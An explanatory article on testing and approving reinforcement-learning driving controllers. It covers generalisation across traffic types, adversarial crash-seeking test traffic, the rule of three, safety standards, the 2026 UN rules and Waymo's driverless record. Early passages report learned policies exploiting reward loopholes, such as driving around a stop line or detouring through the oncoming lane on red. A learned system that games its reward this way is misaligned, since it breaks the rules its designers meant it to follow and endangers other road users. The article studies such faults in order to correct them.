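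Policies can also overfit to replayed traffic, just as easily as to self-play traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained only among replayed drivers were at fault in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios with such drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove all the cars.

Longer training didn't close the gap in BehaviorBench. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their policy at different stages of training. Its collision rate stayed close to zero when the other vehicles used the same policy, but in IDM traffic it remained about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

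They consider Gigaflow's random driving styles a convincing answer, although the approach required a very long training run. Random styles helped only slightly in their own tests. A policy that they trained with random styles and then set to drive normally was at fault in 3.7% of the interactive scenarios with IDM traffic, compared with 4.0% for the policy trained without them.

### More training, new rewards or human data

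The Tartu team proposes two remedies: training larger networks for longer, and teaching the traffic rules explicitly instead of waiting for them to emerge.

Greater scale could plausibly fix some of the faults. Gigaflow had over 160 times as much driving experience as the Transformer. The Transformer's roughly 18 billion steps may have been too few to learn even reliable merging, which Gigaflow's cars learned late. Gigaflow also hardly ever ran a red light, although the Tartu team believes it modelled the lights and the penalty for running them in nearly the same way as Gigaflow. But larger networks made little difference in the team's early experiments, and Deep Sets usually drove worse than the Transformer despite having 11 times the experience.

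With more training, policies are most likely to improve at keeping clearance and making tight turns, provided the training maps contain such turns. More training is less likely to fix a loophole in the reward, because it makes a policy better at collecting reward, including reward it gets by driving around a stop line. A policy also has no reason to learn that a stop line gives others priority if ignoring the line doesn't reduce its reward when it drives among copies of itself.

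Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, took a policy that had completed 100 billion steps of self-play with random driving styles and trained it for another billion steps. At-fault collisions in BehaviorBench's interactive scenarios fell from 3.75% to 2.17%, averaged over eight kinds of traffic. But the overall score rose only from 58.5 to 58.7, because the most common failure was hesitation. The original policy ran out of time in 23.1% of the tests, typically while waiting for a gap, and the extra training fixed only 4.9% of these cases.

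Wei and colleagues' own method uses the same billion steps, but when a car fails, the software returns to an earlier moment and lets the policy try again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful attempt only if the attempt causes no new or earlier accident for any other vehicle and succeeds again with fresh randomness. The policy then learns to repeat the kept attempts in its normal style. This repaired 45.9% of the time-outs and raised the score to 66.6, with at-fault collisions at 2.57%. Simply teaching the policy to imitate its own aggressive style produced a similar score, 65.4, but raised at-fault collisions to 4.46%.

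The Tartu team suggests an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red, so that a detour through the oncoming lane no longer helps. A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be as easy to add. Giving way at a stop line is harder, because the team hasn't found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

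Adding a small amount of human data reduced at-fault collisions and made the remaining ones less severe. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy also took longer to complete a task, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Discounting makes a reward worth slightly less the later it arrives, so a policy trained on reward alone tends to drive as fast as it can without being penalized. In the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the policies trained with human data were still at fault in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute some of these to replayed cars that cut in too abruptly for any driver to avoid.

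Distelzweig and colleagues combine the unchanged policy with a rule-based planner. The planner considers 15 ways of continuing along the lane and follows the best. If every one would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the software simulates the learned policy's eight most likely commands for one second each and picks the best. In the interactive scenarios, the combination cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.8% with IDM traffic and from 21.2% to 11.5% with replayed human drivers.

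None of these changes prepares a policy for imperfect perception. The Tartu policies receive the exact position of every nearby object, even objects behind a wall. The team will also have to train a policy with hidden objects and measurement errors before they can use it in the city.

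## Testing and approval before public roads

Before a learned controller drives on public roads, its developer has to find out how it fails and how often. Tests usually begin in simulation, where crashes cause no injury or damage, and move closer to real traffic as the results improve. The later tests are more realistic but slower and more expensive, so they cover far fewer situations.

### From the simulator to a driverless car

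Suppose a company wants to turn the 2019 parking-lot controller into a product that parks a customer's car with nobody inside. The controller would go through stages like these:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | collisions in millions of situations, loopholes in the reward | anything the simulator leaves out, such as late brakes or laser reflections |
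| Hardware tests | late commands, lost messages, actuators that respond differently from the model | the behaviour of real people, most sensor errors |
| Closed track | the whole car's braking, steering and sensing around staged obstacles | situations that nobody thought to stage |
| Supervised road driving | real traffic, weather and roadworks | rare crashes, and what would have happened without the supervisor |
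| Limited driverless service | the results of the car's own decisions | crashes too rare for a small fleet to encounter |

This controller would not get past simulation, because even its best policy collided in 6.1% of tasks. If the company fixed that, it would next connect the car's onboard computer, and perhaps real brakes and steering, to a simulated car park. On a car chip a tenth as fast as the desktop processor used in 2019, the network would need 12 of the 20 milliseconds available for each command, leaving only 8 for the rest of the software.

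During supervised driving, a person sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety, because a nervous supervisor takes over more often and most takeovers don't prevent a crash. The company can continue each drive in simulation from the moment of the takeover to estimate what the car would have done, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

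Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because supervisors may unconsciously help it through difficult situations. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stands to benefit from this argument, since few competitors have driven many miles without a supervisor. But the problem is real, because when a supervisor nudges the wheel before a tight gap, no one can see how the policy would have handled it.

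### The rule of three

Testing without a crash puts an upper limit on a car's crash rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the car fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n failure-free trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

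Twenty successful parking attempts show only that the failure rate is below about 15%. A company needs 30,000 attempts without a collision to show that its car hits something in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. At five minutes each, those attempts would take 2,500 hours.

Deaths are much rarer. The federal road safety agency's latest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths on US roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a developer needs

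3 / (1.02 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 294 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 mph would take more than 13 years.

Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving. The table applies the rule to the national death rate and to two crash rates that Waymo publishes for human drivers on comparable streets in the cities it serves.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
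|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 294 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |

A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing such a test without a death, because it would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over 294 million miles. After a single death, the developer would need about 465 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

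The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the car's later use. A thousand laps of one empty car park provide much less information than a thousand visits to different ones.

### Whether old miles still count

The rule of three applies to one fixed controller. Retraining changes a network's weights, so its commands can change in any situation, including those the old version handled well. Strictly, the count of test miles then restarts at zero. A company that released a new network every month and relied on test miles alone would have to drive 294 million miles a month to compare each version with the human death rate.

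Discarding all the old miles after a network update is too strict. If the brakes, the sensors and any safety filter stay the same, the old miles are still evidence about them. To check the network itself, the developer can replay the old drives and compare the two versions' commands. If the commands are practically identical on all but 0.1% of the 294 million miles, for example, the developer can concentrate new tests on the 294,000 miles where they differ.

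This comparison works only while both versions keep the car on nearly the same path. Once the new version brakes earlier or picks another gap, the recorded traffic no longer reacts as real drivers would. The new network may also have a fault that appears only in situations missing from the old drives. The old drives therefore help a developer decide where to test a retrained network, but they can't replace the tests.

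### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, so some researchers train the traffic around the car to make the car fail. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested two neural networks that follow another car on a simulated motorway, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both were meant to stay two seconds behind the car in front.

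Each network had already passed ten hours of conventional tests without a collision. The imitation network looked safer because it never came closer than 24 m to the car ahead, while the other network came as close as 8 m.

Kuutti and his co-authors then trained a third network to drive the car in front. This adversary's reward at each step was 1 divided by the follower's time gap in seconds, capped at 100, so the reward was highest when the follower was very close. The adversary could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Because the lead car behaved plausibly, any collision would expose a weakness in the follower. In an earlier study, the adversary had approached from behind at high speed, so the crash was very hard to avoid and revealed little about the controller.

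The table shows the average number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 episodes.

| Speed range of the car in front | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In 50,000 episodes each, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning network crashed 16 times. The conventional tests had therefore ranked the two in the wrong order, at least for how they respond to hostile driving.

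The crashes also showed that the imitation network failed because it kept accelerating whenever the time gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was braking. For example, a follower at 25 m/s with a 60 m gap is 2.4 seconds behind, so it speeds up. If the car in front has already slowed to 12 m/s, the gap is shrinking by 13 m every second. The adversary learned to create such situations and then brake as hard as it could.

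The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each training run tended to converge on a single way of causing crashes, and that way differed between runs, so another run might have exposed a weakness that these missed. The rule of three doesn't help here because it assumes trials drawn from typical driving, and these trials involve an opponent that changes as it learns.

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same idea with traffic in several lanes. They built a simulated highway from recordings of drivers in Michigan, where the tested car crashed with a frequency of about one in a million. They then trained a network to control the nearest other vehicle. It earned 1 for hitting the tested car and lost 1 if the surrounding vehicles hit each other. After four days of training, the crash frequency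 was 28.6%, about 290,000 times as high. (The paper puts the increase at three million, which doesn't match its own figures.)

A car driven by a reinforcement learning policy crashed in only 10% of tests with hostile traffic that had been trained against a different car, which followed fixed rules. This doesn't show that the learned policy was safer than the fixed rules, because traffic trained against the learned policy might have caused more crashes.

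Most of the roughly 50,000 generated crashes were of little use to a developer because the other vehicle drove into the tested car while it was going straight ahead. The team therefore repeated the training using only manoeuvres that recorded drivers had made in the same situation. The new crashes mainly involved sharp cut-ins and two cars moving into the same lane at once. They showed that the tested car was poor at avoiding vehicles beside it while changing lanes, which the developer could fix.

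### From staged crashes to a real-world rate

A 28.6% crash frequency among hostile drivers isn't a prediction for ordinary roads. To get one, researchers have to correct for how much more often the dangerous manoeuvres occur in the test. They do this with importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight:

weight = probability of the traffic's manoeuvres on real roads / their probability in the test.

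The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one passing car in 10,000 cuts in sharply, and the tested car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million passes. If half of the passing cars in the test cut in, a thousand passes produce about 500 cut-ins and five crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the test rate, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 5 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in a million. In ordinary traffic, it would take about five million passes to get five crashes.

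This is harder with many vehicles over a long drive, because the weight is the product of one factor per manoeuvre. If the test makes ten manoeuvres in a row twice as likely as they are on the road, the weight shrinks by a factor of 1,024. Weights that vary this much from crash to crash make the estimate unreliable.

Feng, Sun and colleagues in the Michigan group published a solution in *Nature* in 2023, titled *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They let the surrounding vehicles drive normally almost all the time. At critical moments, a network set the probability that one selected vehicle would make a dangerous move. The factor for every other manoeuvre was 1, so the weights varied much less. The network's reward penalised crashes that had large weights, which contribute most to the uncertainty.

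To train a network to cause crashes, researchers kept only the steps from which a crash could soon follow. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned the task from the remaining steps, while the same algorithm learned nothing useful from the complete data.

The table shows how many tests the team needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%, at a 90% confidence level.

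| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The team checked the method on the two-lane highway. In 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about 37 times, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. In 3.15 million tests with trained traffic, it crashed about 10,000 times. After weighting, the results from trained traffic agreed with those from ordinary traffic on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speed differences at impact, within the precision of the tests.

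The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on physical tracks among virtual vehicles, so it could crash into them without damage. The car must have crashed in at least about one in six of the 156 tests to reach this precision.

The result is only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic. If sharp cut-ins in the example happen once in 5,000 passes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more tests won't correct the error. The test traffic also has to include every event that can cause a crash. If it never contains a lorry that sheds its load, the estimate leaves out those crashes.

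Feng and colleagues varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and they name weather as a possible extension. Virtual vehicles don't reflect laser light, so these tests can't show how often a car would fail to detect a real vehicle. The estimated rate therefore covers only driving decisions among other vehicles, though these decisions are a large part of the problem.

### Checking the simulator

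A simulator can give precise results that don't match how a policy drives a real car. In the Parma project, both policies had a perfect success rate in simulation, but one steered erratically on the road.

Engineers can check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on the road, then comparing measurements they can take on every drive, such as stopping distances, deviations from the path and gaps when another car cuts in. This shows whether the simulator predicts which policy does better on these measures and by how much. Crashes are too rare to compare directly, since checking a predicted rate of one death per 300 million miles would take several hundred million real miles. Good agreement on the other measures makes the predicted crash rate more believable but doesn't confirm it.

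Simulators also need a sensible way to score driving. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains why average distance from a human driver's recorded position at each moment is a poor score. If the human drove at 100 km/h, a car that safely follows the same lane at 70 km/h is 18.75 m away on average, while one that swerves 1.8 m to the right and leaves the road is only 0.9 m away. NAVSIM, an earlier benchmark from the same researchers, therefore scores safety, comfort and progress. In a simplified version of its score, the slower car gets 0.70 and the swerving car gets 0.

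NAVSIM simulates a planned path for a few seconds without letting the policy replan. It also does not account for the computing power a policy needs, and some high-scoring entries were too large or too slow for a typical car. In 2026, KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab therefore organised a challenge with AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that draws new camera images from the car's new position after each action.

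Each policy has to fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The organisers run the official tests on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries and allow every team the same number of attempts, which makes it hard to tune a policy to the test. A shared simulator avoids mismatched rules like those that lowered the Tartu policies' scores in CARLA.

Still, the challenge mainly compares policies with one another. A policy may rank first because it handles AlpaSim's rendering or simulated traffic well. Researchers could check this by driving several entries on real roads and comparing the two rankings. KE:SAI has a research vehicle for real-world tests that could make this possible.

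### Standards for a learned component

No test described so far is enough on its own, so safety standards call for several kinds of evidence. ISO 26262, the established standard for electronics in cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a program that crashes. A neural network can cause an accident without any such fault. For example, the Tartu policy drove around a stop line while its software was working as trained.

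ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases as "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it identify situations in which a system without faults would be dangerous, reduce the risk, and search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. Adversarial tests suit that search well. An encounter with a moving pedestrian would be a known dangerous situation for the parking-lot controller.

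ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies more specifically to AI in road vehicles. It extends the safety work to the choice and quality of training data, the requirements a trained model must meet, and monitoring after release. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, much of the data comes from the simulator, so the developer has to justify the simulated cars, roads and pedestrians as well as the network.

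UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards that the argument has to consider but leaves the choice of technology and test methods to the developer. Part of a safety case for the parking product might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
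|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely steers towards an obstacle | random and adversarial simulations | does the simulated car behave like the real one? |
| The real car responds as simulated | hardware and track measurements | worn brakes, cold tyres, a full load |
| A safety filter stops the car if the policy errs | a proof about the filter, plus track tests | obstacles that the sensors miss |
| A retrained network is no worse than the old one | comparison on the same tests before release | faults outside those tests |

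This format makes weak points easier to find. For example, a reviewer can accept the simulation results but still reject the product because nobody measured the brakes with a full load. However, the argument can look complete while omitting a hazard nobody thought of, which is one reason for independent review and monitoring after release.

### Government rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A summary on the newspaper's page gives January 2027 as the rules' starting date.

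Manufacturers must maintain audited safety management throughout the vehicle's life, run credible tests, and provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). After release, they must monitor and report the system's performance, and the car must record data about its automated driving.

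The rules set no single crash rate that every car must achieve. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which analyzes the draft, describes the safety case as central, in contrast to one fixed performance limit. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

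This flexibility suits learned controllers, because a developer could train a network to pass any fixed list of tests. It also gives assessors more responsibility. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

The UN forum prepared two texts. One is a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members, the UK and Japan. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States and China have to write into their own law before it binds a manufacturer. National rules therefore still differ:

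- **European Union:** Manufacturers need approval before they can sell a fully automated vehicle. The EU's 2022 regulation (2022/1426) requires an assessment of the safety management system as well as tests of the vehicle. It covers automated valet parking, the use imagined here for the parking-lot controller.
- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system of approvals in place in the second half of 2027.
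- **United States:** Manufacturers have traditionally certified their own vehicles against federal standards, without federal approval of the driving software before sale. States such as California issue permits. A federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and demand corrections.
- **China:** A mandatory national standard was awaiting approval in June 2026.

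China's standard will contain more detailed technical requirements than the UN text. It covers Level 3 systems, which may need a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human help within their permitted area. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) also mentions stronger rules on user training to prevent misuse. Wang (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, adds that the standard includes standardised test scenarios.

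These rules apply to a vehicle or a complete driving system in a defined area of use, not to a neural network by itself, so the manufacturer has to show how the network, sensors, brakes and any safety filter work together.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has published the most extensive crash record of a driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its data page, Waymo compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

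| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain such a gap, even though three is a small number. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, is still 85% below the human figure.

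The comparison counts every crash that meets the definition, whoever was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any reported injury, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage in those categories look slightly smaller than it is.

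The benefit varies by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. This fits the premise of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that a car can avoid causing crashes but can't stop others from driving into it.

Waymo's driving record is still too small to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even if no crash had been fatal, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the current US rate. Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths. It cites reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which a simulated Waymo car replaced one of the human drivers. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and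 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator.

The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison excludes motorways, and the cities get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. A different company's car, or a Waymo in a snowy city, would need its own evidence.

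### One controller inside a larger system

Waymo's record reflects its whole service. The cars combine cameras, laser scanners and radar with detailed maps, and they can send a person a request for advice in unusual situations. Learned models plan the driving, but a separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. According to Waymo, this layer is AI-based and built partly with reinforcement learning, so engineers can't easily prove how it will behave.

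Waymo presents the layer as essential and criticises designs in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such end-to-end systems. The crash record supports Waymo's combination of parts, but it can't show that the layer is necessary, because Waymo hasn't published a comparison with the same cars without it.

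A fleet's crash record doesn't show how safe the learned planner is by itself, because the record also depends on the layer that checks the planner's paths. Suppose a planner proposes a path that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and the checking layer blocks all but one in 1,000 of these paths. The fleet then crashes once every 10 million miles. If another company used the same planner without the layer, its cars would crash 1,000 times as often. A much better planner with a weaker layer could produce the same fleet record.

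The record also combines many versions of the software because, according to Waymo, splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. Before each release, Waymo relies instead on its safety framework, which includes simulations, other tests and acceptance criteria for the new version. It also uses a learned "critic" to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo (2025) describes the aim as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also the standard in the UN rules.

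If the fleet drives safely through release after release, Waymo's approval process probably works, which is also useful evidence about the next release. But hundreds of millions of miles driven by older versions could hide a rare fault in the latest network. The fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, a single version would need almost a year and a half to reach 294 million.

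Only more frequent events can give faster warnings. With the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about a month without one would be enough to show, by the rule of three, that the system's rate is lower. Counting the paths that the checking layer blocks could reveal a worse planner even sooner, before anyone is hurt. Waymo's account does not include this count, which an outside engineer would need for each software version to judge the learned controller separately from the system around it.
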